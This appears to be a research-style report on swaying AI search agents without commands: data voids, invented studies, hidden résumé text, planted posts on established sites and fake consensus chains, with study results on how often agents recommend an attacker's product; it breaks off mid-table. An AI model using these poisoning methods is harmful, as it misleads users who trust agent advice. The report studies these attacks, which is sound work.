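# Web content written to sway AI agents without giving them instructions

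## What it means to sway an AI agent without giving it instructions

An AI agent is a language model that reads outside material and then chooses or acts for a user, for example by searching the web, buying a product or ranking job applicants. Much of that material comes from people who gain from the outcome. Some of them hide orders to the model in their text. Others use instruction-free manipulation, which is content that shifts a model's judgment through claims, style or selection of evidence without giving it a command. For example, they may cite a study that never took place, or type a list of skills in white on a white résumé.

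Suppose a user asks an agent for a good camera. The agent runs a search, reads five pages and names one camera. Four of the pages are ordinary reviews and shop listings. A seller wrote the fifth to sway the agent. It repeats the words a buyer would type, cites a laboratory test and calls the seller's camera the top choice of professionals. A choice shift is the change in the probability that an agent picks an option when only the content under test changes. If the agent picks the seller's camera 20 times in 100 when the fifth page is an ordinary listing, and 45 times in 100 when it is the page written to sway the agent, the choice shift is 25 percentage points.

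Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, measured a shift of about that size on a commercial product. They listed invented cameras on their own website and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search service, to choose between these and real cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the invented cameras at a rate of 34.0% with plain listings and 59.4% with doctored ones, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. The doctored pages contained a hidden command, so this result measures the effect of prompt injection, and the product has changed since 2024. But an AI search service also reads pages without commands before it makes a recommendation.

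### From page to decision

The system first decides whether to search the web. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, cites an audit by Schulte and colleagues in which ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs. A newly published page could not have influenced the answer in those runs.

If the system searches, it turns the question into queries. Solis, in *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*, quotes Google's explanation that AI Mode breaks a question into subtopics and issues many queries at once. A request for a good camera might become separate searches on price, lenses and low-light performance, and a seller can target any of them.

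A search engine then returns ranked results. The model receives each one as a web address, a title, a short summary called a snippet and, where the system can fetch it, the text of the page. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a test bed for search agents from stored Google results. They could get only the snippet for about 30% of the ordinary results, because of paywalls and blocks on scraping. For such a page, the model may read only a line or two of summary.

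The selected content enters the context window, which is the text available to the model when it produces an answer. The model compares the cameras, then either searches again or answers. The user may read the answer, click a link, buy a camera or ignore the advice. An answer can also come close to being an action. When Chen and colleagues asked agents to recommend add-on software, some answers included the command to install it.

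Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave the name generative engine to a search system that retrieves pages and has a language model write one answer from them, usually with citations. They also coined generative engine optimization (GEO), which now covers any changing or publishing of content so that such engines retrieve, cite or recommend it more often. For the chance that an answer cites a given page, Martinez gives a simple product:

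P(cited) = P(search runs) × P(page retrieved, given a search) × P(page cited, given retrieval)

In the ChatGPT audit, 42.2% of runs included a search. If, hypothetically, a page were retrieved in 10% of those runs and appeared in the answer 30% of the times it was retrieved, it would appear in about 1.3% of all answers. A rewrite that doubled the last rate to 60% would look very successful in a test of only retrieved pages, but the page would still appear in only about 2.5% of all answers.

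Most experiments in this field test only retrieved pages. Aggarwal and colleagues gave their model the top five Google results. Nestaas and colleagues told Bing which website to search, and Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's page was already in the results. The effects they report are therefore on an agent that has already retrieved the page, and a seller would still have to get the page retrieved.

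### Why an obedient model is still open to persuasion

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that makes it do something other than its assigned task. It is overt when the text contains commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as instructions in outside content meant to make the model do something the user did not ask for. Models are vulnerable because they take in the user's request and the web page as one run of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that the technology does not inherently distinguish instructions from data.

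One response is to train models to put the user's instructions ahead of anything in retrieved text that looks like an instruction. Even if this training always worked, and the model ignored an order on the fifth page to recommend only one camera, it would still read about the laboratory test and the professionals' verdict, because it needs evidence for the recommendation the user requested. Much of the available evidence about cameras comes from people who sell them. Nestaas and colleagues observed in 2024 that an attacker only has to persuade the model that one product is better, while the model goes on following the user's instructions. The training doesn't prevent this, because the persuasion doesn't conflict with those instructions.

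To resist the fifth page, the model would need a way to tell whether the laboratory test took place. OpenAI concedes that when filters screen what an agent reads for well-developed manipulation, spotting a malicious input becomes the same problem as spotting a lie, often without the context that would expose it. The way models weigh evidence can make this harder. Martinez summarizes experiments by Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), who altered web texts on disputed questions and found that models strongly favored text that directly addressed the question, often giving this more weight than signs of credibility such as scientific references. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, but the finding helps explain why a seller would copy the buyer's own words.

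Much of this material is like ordinary advertising, which shoppers have always relied on and nobody calls an attack. Nestaas and colleagues doubted whether a shop deserves blame for describing its phones as the best and cheapest because buyers search in those terms. Matching a page to likely queries is accepted practice in ordinary search engine optimization (SEO), which aims to rank pages well in lists of links. But a person looking at a list of links can see which site belongs to the seller. Chen and colleagues point out that the user of a search agent relies on its synthesis and no longer inspects the results, so a seller's claim can reach the user as the agent's own advice.

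### Three properties that sort the cases

It is possible to sort the material without guessing at anyone's motives, by asking whether the text commands the model, whether it is hidden from human readers, and whether it is false. (Motive matters for the separate question of benign, rational and Byzantine faults, that is, of accident, self-interest and unrestricted harm.)

| Example | Commands the model? | Hidden from readers? | False? | Where it belongs |
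|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clearer product page | No | No | No | Honest GEO, the baseline for comparison |
| An invented clinical trial | No | No | Yes | Instruction-free manipulation |
| White-on-white skills in a résumé | No | Yes | Depends on the applicant | Instruction-free manipulation by data injection |
| A hidden "recommend only this" | Yes | Yes | An order is neither true nor false | Overt prompt injection |
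| An optimized string of meaningless tokens | Not in readable form | Either | It makes no claim | Prompt injection without a readable command |

Each of the three properties has to be checked differently. Reading the text is enough to find a command. Finding hidden text requires comparing the page as a person sees it with the text a machine extracts from it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) bases one of its two résumé detectors on this comparison. Finding a false claim requires checking it against the facts, which an agent with five pages and a few seconds is poorly placed to do.

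The table includes the clearer product page because its author influences the agent through the same channel as an author who lies. Martinez proposes four tests for telling them apart: the rewrite keeps the facts intact, the evidence is verifiable, the page hides no commands, and the commercial interest is disclosed without made-up attacks on competitors. The table probably should have a column for disclosure, since a page can be true, visible and free of commands and still present an advertisement as a review. A true page can also break a platform's rules. Google tells site owners that creating separate content for every variation of a search violates its spam policy when the primary purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI responses.

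The invented trial is the central case. Its simplest form is a single false statement, but several pages can also give a false impression of how they relate to one another. In a Wall Street Journal column carried by Mint, Christopher Mims described how the optimization firm First Page Sage promotes its clients. To promote a hot tub, for example, the firm places a phrase such as "highest-rated for sciatica" on at least ten websites, most of them owned by its other clients. Each post alone is ordinary puffery, but together they look like independent opinions even though they all come from one firm.

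Skills written in white text on a white résumé background are an example of data injection, which is hidden text that adds false or extra facts but gives no instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that over 90% of the hidden insertions in real résumés were data injection, but they call all the insertions prompt injection. Data injection isn't prompt injection in the narrower sense of the term, because a screening model that counts the hidden skills is still doing the job its operator gave it. These skills are also hard to place in a taxonomy by Google DeepMind researchers. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, the taxonomy separates hidden instructions, which exploit what an agent perceives, from authoritative or emotional content, which exploits how it reasons. The white-text skills are hidden like the instructions, but they influence the model as evidence.

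An optimized string is a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, which an attacker adjusts until the model's output moves toward the one the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues note that the result is often meaningless to a human reader. It contains no claim for the model to evaluate, so it does not work by persuasion. Such strings fall outside the subject of this report, as do hidden commands.

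Chen and colleagues have the best current evidence that the difference between commands and claims matters in practice. They ran 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted how often the final answer recommended the attacker's product. Commands hidden in the code of the top-ranked page worked in 2 of 572 cases (0.3%). False facts written in the third person and hidden in the same places on that page worked in 14 (2.4%). This is the cleanest comparison in the study because only the wording changed, but it rests on few successes, and 8 of the 14 came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

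Visible material was far more effective. A forged institutional source, which also took over only the top result, succeeded in 14.2% of cases. Three pages that appeared to agree independently reached 24.8%, and a chain in which a review cites the forged authority and a forum post cites both reached 37.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training aimed at instructions, which these pages do not contain. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the training. Susceptibility also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's product, while Gemini 3 Flash endorsed it in 31.4% of cases.

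Overt commands to AI agents are common enough on the open web for researchers to count. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added finds from two other scanning services, and confirmed about 15,300 injections, roughly 1,500 of which were meant to improve someone's reputation. In their tests, models complied at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. The researchers found the injections by searching for variants of an order to ignore earlier instructions. That method cannot detect an invented trial or a planted superlative, and the work discussed here includes no comparable count of those.

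### Who gains and who may lose

The seller gains first, and the sums are large enough to support an industry. Mims reports a Similarweb estimate that chatbot links sent people to websites more than 230 million times a month, triple the figure a year earlier. Evan Bailyn, who runs First Page Sage and has a stake in the number, told him that AI now supplies an average of 44% of his clients' referrals. Many of those clients are little-known makers of products such as industrial fittings. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, explained to Mims that being little known helps because a model with little information about a subject is easier to sway.

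An attack on one product's page can make an AI recommend a rival product less often. In another test by Nestaas and colleagues, Bing always recommended both of two invented cameras when neither page contained an attack. When one page carried a hidden command, Bing recommended that page's camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending the attacker's camera every time, so the whole gap came from recommending the rival less often.

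The harm to the user depends on the product. Mims thinks the top answer is probably a worthwhile option in most cases, and a buyer steered from one decent hot tub to another loses little. Bad advice on medicine or a legal claim does more harm, and the user is less likely to notice it.

Platforms stand to lose their users' trust, but they also helped create the demand. Aggarwal and colleagues presented GEO as a remedy for website owners who lose visitors when an engine answers questions directly, so even honest publishers have a reason to write for the model. When Mims asked about manipulation, Google replied that its AI search features rely on ranking systems it has hardened over years against tricks such as keyword stuffing. Those systems determine which pages reach the model, but not how much the model relies on those pages' claims.

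## Rewriting a page so that an AI answer uses more of it

Once the camera seller's page is among the five that an agent has retrieved, the seller can edit it and see whether the answer draws on it more, but cannot change the other four pages, the user's question or the model. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this kind of editing in a 2023 experiment, and most later work copies their design.

They assembled 10,000 queries, ranging from real Bing and Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford college, and set aside 1,000 for testing. For each query, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of the top five Google results and told it to write an answer with a citation after every sentence. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it, and generated the answer again with the other four pages unchanged.

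"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" tested nine rewriting strategies, each on its own. Three added quotations, citations or statistics as evidence. Five changed the style, making the text more fluent, simpler, more authoritative, more technical or richer in unusual words. The ninth was keyword stuffing, an old SEO trick of packing a page with words from the query.

### Measuring a page's share of an answer

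In a list of links each page has one rank, but a written answer can cite the same page in several sentences of different lengths. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore count the words in the sentences that cite a page. They give later sentences less weight, on the assumption that people are more likely to read the beginning. The result is the position-adjusted word count:

score of page c = [Σ |s| × e^(−pos(s)/|S|)] ÷ total words in the answer

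The sum runs over the sentences that cite page c, where |s| is the number of words in sentence s and pos(s) is its position in the answer. When a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally. Aggarwal and colleagues do not define |S| or say whether positions start at 0 or 1. In the example below, |S| is the number of sentences in the answer and positions start at 0.

Suppose an answer about cameras has three sentences and two sources, an independent review and the seller's page:

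| Sentence | Words | Source cited | Weight | Credit to review | Credit to seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | Review | 1.000 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Second | 10 | Both | 0.717 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Third | 30 | Seller | 0.513 | 0 | 15.4 |
| Total | 60 | | | 23.6 | 19.0 |

Dividing by the 60 words in the answer gives scores of 0.393 for the review and 0.316 for the seller. Aggarwal and colleagues then rescale the scores to add up to 100%, so the review gets 55.4% and the seller 44.6%. (Counting positions from 1 would shrink every weight by the same factor, so these shares would not change.) The seller's page accounts for 35 of the 60 words, but the review scores higher because its sentence comes first.

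If an edit leads the model to open with the seller's sentence and close with the review's, the seller's share rises to 70.8%, a relative gain of 59%, although the answer contains the same words. The formula also scores a critical sentence the same as a favorable one. A higher score is therefore not the same as a choice shift, because the model may give the seller's page more room without recommending the camera more often.

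### What "up to 40%" means

With five sources, an even split would give each page 20%. In the experiment, the chosen page averaged 19.3% before any rewriting. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, improving fluency to 24.7% and adding citations to 24.6%. Keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7%. However, an appendix table with error margins puts keyword stuffing level with the unedited page, at 19.8%, so it is safer to conclude that it has no effect than that it hurts.

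The "up to 40%" in the paper's abstract comes from the quotation result, where the rise from 19.3 to 27.2 is a relative gain of 41%, or 7.9 percentage points of the answer. This is the average for the best of nine strategies, tested on one model with pages it had already been given. It does not measure clicks or how often an engine retrieves the page. Martinez complains that commercial claims often turn it into a general promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT.

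Aggarwal and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rate each citation on qualities such as relevance and the likelihood of a click, and the best strategy raised these ratings by 28%. This is weaker evidence because, as Martinez points out, GPT-3.5 belongs to the same model family as the model that wrote the answers, and the researchers had to rescale its poorly calibrated ratings to match the word-count scores.

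In a further test on Perplexity, a commercial generative engine, quotations raised the position-adjusted share from 24.1% to 29.1%. This makes it less likely that the effect was specific to the laboratory setup. But Martinez notes that the test had only 200 examples and that the researchers uploaded the texts as files, so Perplexity never had to find the pages on the web.

The most striking numbers come from a different experiment, in which Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once. When every page gained citations, the share of the page that Google had ranked fifth rose by an average of 115.1%, while the share of the top-ranked page fell by 30.3%. Because the shares must add up to 100%, one page can gain only if another loses. These figures do not forecast what the owner of a fifth-ranked page would gain by editing alone. (Later work on what happens when many sites edit at once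 found that the gains shrink.)

The paper's examples also raise the question of whether the added claims are true. In one, the rewriting model attributed a claim about Swiss chocolate consumption to a survey by a named research group, and the page's visibility rose by 132.4%. In another, it added that robotic involvement in work had grown by "a staggering 70%" in a decade, and visibility rose by 65.5%. The example gives no source for the 70%. Martinez observes that the experiment did not strongly require added statistics or references to be truthful. If a model invents the number, the edit is instruction-free manipulation rather than honest GEO, but the metric still counts the added visibility as a gain.

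### Tests on more tasks and newer models

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested whether such edits lead a model to cite a page earlier in its answer. They used about 1,900 queries in six domains, three for recommending products (retail goods, video games and books) and three for answering questions (from general web searches, news and debates). They tested seven of the GEO strategies and added two methods of their own. One combined all seven, and the other put a summary at the top of the page to guide the model through the page's contents.

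Of the 54 combinations of method and domain, only three produced a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o mini. The summary moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and the combined rewrite moved retail products up by 0.18. No method produced a significant improvement for question answering, or in any domain with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even the largest gain was inconsistent, as 61.0% of retail products kept their rank with the summary, 26.2% rose and 12.8% fell. Adding statistics, one of the better strategies in 2023, moved pages down by 0.80 places on debate questions.

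A non-significant result doesn't prove that an edit has no effect. Improving fluency moved debate pages up by 0.32 places, more than the summary did for video games, but there were only 142 debate queries and the results varied widely. Still, the edits' average effects are small compared with the effect of position. When Puerto and colleagues placed a document first in the context window, it rose by 2.77 places in retail and 0.70 in news. They conclude that traditional SEO matters more than rewriting a page for the model. That comparison somewhat favors SEO, because it assumes that the SEO has already got the page to the top.

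The same kinds of edit looked much better in 2023, and Puerto and colleagues attribute this mainly to the metric, since a model can write more words about a page without citing it any sooner. They also argue that the 2023 results support their own, because the scores fall when the metric takes position into account. But the score for quotations falls only from 27.8 to 27.2, and the score for unedited pages falls too, from 19.5 to 19.3. Quotations therefore kept nearly all of their advantage, so the two sets of results probably differ because of the models, pages and tasks as well as the metric.

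Shopping is a more natural use for rank, because a place near the top of a product list has commercial value. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) collected 7,151 detailed requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods. One person, for example, wanted sturdy leather sandals after a pair broke within three days. The researchers matched each request with ten Amazon listings, asked GPT-4o to rank them, and had a model that had not seen the request rewrite one listing.

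Bagga and colleagues began with 15 hand-written rewriting prompts based on common GEO advice. Ten made little difference or lowered the product's rank. The best, which told the model to highlight a product's unique advantages, raised the product by 0.71 places on average. They then automated the search for a better prompt. They tested each prompt on 100 requests and gave the results and the history of earlier attempts to another model, which proposed a revision. After ten rounds, they kept the version that did best on a separate set of requests. All 15 prompts then raised the product's rank, by between 0.68 and 1.61 places. Even a prompt for writing short stories, included because it was expected to fail, went from lowering the product by 4.03 places to raising it by 1.22.

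The advantage looks smaller in a 2026 revision of the study, which used five newer ranking models. Automated optimization improved on the hand-written prompt in 63 of 75 combinations of prompt and model, but many of the hand-written prompts had done so badly that the improved versions still didn't raise the product's ranking. With GPT-5, the effect of the optimized prompts ranged from a loss of 0.50 places to a gain of 0.11, and only four of the 15 produced a gain, compared with 14 of 15 with Llama. The search used no feedback from GPT-5, which may explain part of the difference. However, it did use feedback from Gemini, where only six of the 15 prompts produced a gain.

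### Learning the rules from the answers

Rules for rewriting a page can be learned from the pages a model has already used, rather than guessed. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AutoGEO that does this. For each query, a language model explains the difference between the page that got the most room in the answer and the page that got the least. Further steps condense these explanations, merge tens of thousands of them into general rules, and remove rules that are vague or spurious. A rewriting model then applies the remaining rules to new pages.

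The rules call for covering a topic comprehensively and explaining causes or, for shopping queries, giving step-by-step instructions and clear recommendations. Any two of the Gemini, GPT and Claude engines shared about 79% to 84% of their rules on the same set of research questions. The overlap between the rules for research questions and those for shopping questions was only about 35%. The subject apparently matters more than the engine, which fits Puerto and colleagues' finding that a method may help in one domain and do nothing in another.

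On queries from the 2023 benchmark, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writing the answers, AutoGEO raised the edited page's share from 19.4% to 34.9%. In the same test, the old quotation strategy raised it to only 23.1%, a relative gain of 19%, compared with 41% in the original experiment. The change of model may not be the only reason for the smaller gain, because Wu and colleagues also drew their pages from a different collection. With Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, AutoGEO raised the share only from 19.3% to 22.3%.

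Rewriting a page in ordinary prose can increase its share of an AI answer more than adding hidden commands does. On research questions with Gemini, two hidden-command attacks modeled on the work of Nestaas and colleagues raised the target page's share of the answer from 20.2% to about 31%, while AutoGEO's rewrite raised it to 43.8%. It's unclear how much of the gain comes from better prose and how much from added length, since a rule that demands comprehensive coverage may also lengthen the page. Martinez recommends including a placebo edit of similar length in such experiments.

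Publishers seldom know every question that might lead a reader to a page. In *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization*, Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos (2026) tried to infer the missing material from the page itself. Their system extracts the relationships stated in the text, looks up closely related concepts in a database of facts, and adds a clause or sentence when the page omits a concept that several parts of it point to. The page's position-adjusted share rose by 12.6% in relative terms for single queries, and by 15.9% when they phrased each question five ways. Across the five phrasings, 66% of the pages gained on average, but only 22.2% did at least as well as before on every phrasing, so the same edit can help with one version of a question and hurt with another.

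### Retrieval, citation and influence

None of these experiments tests whether an edit affects retrieval. Aggarwal and colleagues thought any effect on search rankings would probably be small, because links and domain names stay the same. Bagga and colleagues expected a rewrite to have little effect on retrieval as long as it preserved the meaning.

SAGEO Arena, a test by Kim and colleagues that Martinez describes, contradicts that expectation. It restores the missing steps. For each of 2,700 queries, it searches a collection of 171,003 documents, reranks the results and then writes an answer. Rewriting the body text reduced a page's average presence in the first 20 results by about 9%, its presence in the top ten after reranking by 16%, and its final citations by 6%. Applying AutoGEO to the body alone could cause larger losses. One plausible reason for these losses is that a smooth paraphrase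 drops wording that helped the search system match the page to the query.

These losses are compatible with the gains in the other experiments. If the percentages are relative changes and the model reads only the top ten pages, an edited page reached the model 84% as often as before and received 94% as many citations. On those assumptions, the model was about 12% more likely to cite the page when it read it (0.94 ÷ 0.84 = 1.12).

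The same distinction explains why position and wording can both matter. Martinez cites an experiment by Vishwakarma and colleagues, who ran 252,000 trials with six models and varied 18 factors. A page's relevance to the question and its position in the context did most to determine which source the model cited first. Explicit prices and recent dates also helped, while changes in formatting had little effect. Taking the 45 studies in the survey together, Martinez rates the main techniques as follows:

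| Technique | Strength of the evidence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the page to the question | Strong in controlled tests | The question expresses a clear need |
| Reaching a higher position in the context | Strong | The engine has already retrieved the page |
| Adding figures, definitions and comparisons | Moderate to strong | They are true, sourced and suited to the question |
| Adding prices and recent dates | Moderate | The question is commercial or time-sensitive |
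| Improving headings, tables and page structure | Moderate and mixed | Effects differ between retrieval and citation |
| Improving fluency or simplifying | Weak to moderate | Effects vary by subject and engine |
| Using an authoritative tone | Weak and unstable | It may conflict with the evidence |
| Changing formatting alone | Poor across settings | Gains are occasional and local |
| Keyword stuffing | None or negative | Several benchmarks agree |

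A citation is also an imperfect sign of influence. Martinez summarizes a 2023 audit of four commercial engines in which only 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to. An engine may cite a page for something the page doesn't contain, or use a page's facts without citing it. Martinez suggests measuring influence by generating the answer with and without the page and comparing which facts and wording change. For a seller, the relevant change is which product the model recommends, and most GEO studies don't measure this. The shopping experiments come closer, but a rise of one place in a list of ten may not change what the user buys.

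The evidence is thinner still for actual visits. In a study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki that Martinez reviews, a website edited some of its pages and ChatGPT referrals rose to 5.7 times their earlier level. But referrals to the unedited pages had already risen to 3.5 times their earlier level, because ChatGPT itself was growing. Allowing for that growth, the researchers estimated that the edits multiplied referrals by 1.82, and a conservative placebo test did not rule out chance (p = 0.16). Martinez concludes that no technique in the survey has a demonstrated effect on retrieval or user behavior that is stable over time and across platforms. (The engines' answers also vary from run to run, which makes small effects hard to detect.)

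### The case for helping publishers do this

Aggarwal and colleagues defend GEO as a way to give site owners more control. Owners lose visitors when an engine answers questions directly, and they have little means of finding out how it chose or used their material. Millions of small businesses and individuals depend on being visible online. In ordinary search they compete on factors such as links from other sites, which established companies can acquire more easily. Anyone can improve the text of a page, so Aggarwal and colleagues regard GEO as a way for small publishers to compete with large ones.

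This argument is strongest for a page that is useful but badly written. A small camera shop that adds a verified battery test helps both itself and the buyer, and there seems to be little reason to make it leave its page obscure. The argument is weaker as a claim about equality, because a small shop can edit its page but a large company can pay for thousands of automated tests of its wording. Bagga and colleagues' results suggest that such testing works better than following general advice. The researchers leave open whether platforms should provide optimization tools to all sellers for fairness.

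Wu and colleagues add that optimization can be cooperative, meaning that a page gains visibility while the engine's answers stay at least as useful. They trained a small, cheap rewriting model and rewarded it both for gaining visibility and for keeping the original page's key points. On Gemini and GPT, the quality of the answers mostly held steady or improved, whereas the attacks with hidden commands slightly reduced their clarity and insight. On research questions, however, AutoGEO lowered the precision of Claude's answers, one of the study's measures of faithfulness to sources, from 96.5% to 85.0%, although precision rose on shopping questions. Their general conclusion that visibility does not come at the expense of factual accuracy is too strong for these results.

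Bagga and colleagues told the ranking models to demote manipulative listings, then had an automated attacker search for wording that would rank well and escape notice. One prompt initially demanded extreme superlatives, and its rewrites lost 4.14 places with GPT-5. After the search had turned it into a request for careful, neutral prose that sticks to the facts, its rewrites gained 0.52 places. They take this as evidence that gains come from better content rather than manipulation. In a separate check on an ordinary optimized prompt, three volunteers gave 100 rewrites an average of 91.1 out of 100 for faithfulness to the original listing. That check matters more than the rankings, because the ranking models could penalize exaggeration but could not verify a calmly worded claim.

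## Publishing pages for search agents to find

A seller who edits one page still needs the agent to retrieve it, and the other pages it retrieves may contradict the edited one. Publishing new pages can help with both problems. The seller picks a question that few good sources answer, so a new page has little competition, and repeats the same claim on several sites, so the agent finds it more than once.

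For a seller who wants search agents to recommend its camera, "best camera" is a poor target because reviewers have covered it for years, but "best camera for photographing reptiles through glass" may have only a handful of pages. The seller can publish a page that names its own camera as the answer, then repeat the claim in a ranking, a blog post and a forum thread. An agent that treats these as four independent opinions has good reason to recommend the camera.

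### Data voids

A data void is a search for which little or no reliable content exists. Golebiewski and boyd first described the problem in ordinary search engines. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested it on AI search by building 56 voids around harmless invented claims, using five methods that Golebiewski and boyd had identified:

| Method | Why good pages are scarce | Example from the experiment |
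|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Reliable reports have not appeared yet | Small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red |
| New term | Nobody else uses it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", where sensors and tracking are switched off |
| Outdated term | Writers have stopped covering it | "Heart balm actions", an old type of lawsuit, given a new meaning |
| Reworded concept | The good pages use the usual name | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication |
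| Loaded question | Reputable sites do not address the premise | Governments use 5G towers to move people to rural areas |

The researchers published one page for each claim. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every claim in neutral, excited and skeptical tones. In 31% of the 504 responses, the model cited the page, used its content or listed it as a source. This rate was highest for breaking news and lowest for loaded questions. A skeptical tone did not reliably change whether the page appeared, but it made a warning more likely.

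Some of these responses expressed doubt about the page, but 73.2% of those that cited or used it gave no warning. The questions also helped the attacker because every prompt contained the invented term or claim. Guerra and colleagues assumed that somebody had already exposed the user to it. Someone who asks which supplements are safe for children might not reach a page about one invented supplement.

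A seller therefore needs a question that buyers ask without being prompted and that few other pages answer. The hot tub promoted as "highest-rated for sciatica" is a plausible attempt at this, since people with sciatica may well ask about hot tubs, and few independent reviewers have probably ranked them for it.

### Demonstrations on live products

*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (BBC, 2026) describes the simplest public demonstration. Its reporter, Thomas Germain, spent 20 minutes writing a post on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and the AI Overviews above Google's search results repeated the claim. Claude did not, according to Search Engine Journal.

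Germain's page was almost certainly the source, because he had invented the championship. He had also chosen an unusually easy target. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* noted that Google's data showed a flat line for searches on the topic.

Lily Ray, a search specialist who worked with Germain on the tests, tried a subject that more sites cover, Google's search updates. In January 2026, she published an AI-generated post on her own blog about an update that never happened. AI Overviews presented the update as fact within 24 hours, as she recounts in Search Engine Journal. No other site could have covered the invented update, so her test resembled the breaking-news method.

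Chatbots made similar mistakes in 2024. ThePrint reports that a researcher posted two papers about an invented disease, one of which included the words "this entire paper is made up". Within weeks, Microsoft's Copilot called the disease "intriguing and relatively rare", and Gemini advised users to see an ophthalmologist.

In a television test in March 2026, the program's makers invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fabricated expert reviews, rankings and customer testimonials for it across the web. Several chatbots then named it among their top choices when asked to recommend a smart health bracelet. Unlike the hot-dog question, this was something a real buyer might ask, and the buyer didn't need to know the product's name. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, citing a report in the South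 China Morning Post.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They first recorded which websites ten AI search services cited most. For each service, they then chose the most-cited site on which they could publish. This gave them nine sites, including YouTube, Medium and the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They posted articles to all nine about an invented concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures, so the researchers could recognize its content even in answers that did not cite it.

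Within seven days, eight of the ten services had cited the invented concept, compared with three each for the product and the opinion. A follow-up test suggests that planting works more broadly than the product and opinion results imply. Liu and colleagues invented ten more topics, including products, places and foods, and published three posts on each. Nine of the ten topics were cited by at least one service, and the median topic was cited by five. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post.

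Services cited the planted articles more often than they repeated the articles' distinctive claims. Once a service had begun to cite the product articles, it cited them in 36.4% of its answers but repeated their distinctive claims in only 4.7%. For the invented concept, the rates were 62.9% and 32.2%. These figures exclude services that never cited a topic and the days before the first citation. Across all services, the three topics and the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated its distinctive content. The experiment did not test whether the articles changed which product a service recommended.

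The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days, but Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, was still citing the concept when the test ended four days later. They also paid a vendor $14 for the same service. The vendor placed 13 posts about an invented research method on five sites in 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao had cited one of them and repeated its made-up details. This single purchase is weak evidence of how often such services work.

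### Borrowing an established site

Where the seller publishes matters more than how the page is written, at least in a data void. Guerra and colleagues put some pages on a domain more than six years old that Google indexed automatically. Models drew on those pages in 56% of responses. The rate was 29% for new sites that the researchers submitted to Google by hand, and zero for new sites that they left for search engines to discover.

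By contrast, adding statistics, citations and a summary to the page had no detectable effect. Only ten of the 56 pages lacked these features, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit. But the experiment was large enough to rule out a doubling of the odds.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they published matched articles about five pairs of little-known places. In each pair, one article went on a site that AI services often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first result every time. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts to appear, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citations within a week. Extra posts helped somewhat on a site that services already cited. On Sohu, a Chinese news and publishing site, a topic with 20 posts received 128 citations, compared with 24 for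 a topic with one post. Each number of posts was tested on a different topic, so the topics may explain part of that difference.

Germain and Ray succeeded with their own websites, which seems to contradict these results. They probably succeeded because their sites, unlike one set up for an experiment, already had a history with search engines.

A seller can post on an established site instead of spending years building such a history. On average, about eight of each service's ten most-cited sites accepted posts from ordinary users. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and publish on 22 platforms, and 15 had low or medium barriers to both. Reddit, the site that Google's AI and Grok cited most, was harder to use because it requires new members to build up a reputation and its communities often delete posts. Search engines may therefore be likely to retrieve a page on an established domain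 even if nobody has checked it.

### Making repetition look like agreement

Once the pages reach the agent, their number and variety begin to matter. The experiment by Chen and colleagues isolates this stage, because planted pages replaced between one and three of the ten stored search results. How often the agent recommended the attacker's product depended on both the attack and the model:

| What the attacker plants | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
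|---|---|---|---|
| A command hidden in the page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| False facts hidden in the page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% | 0.0% |
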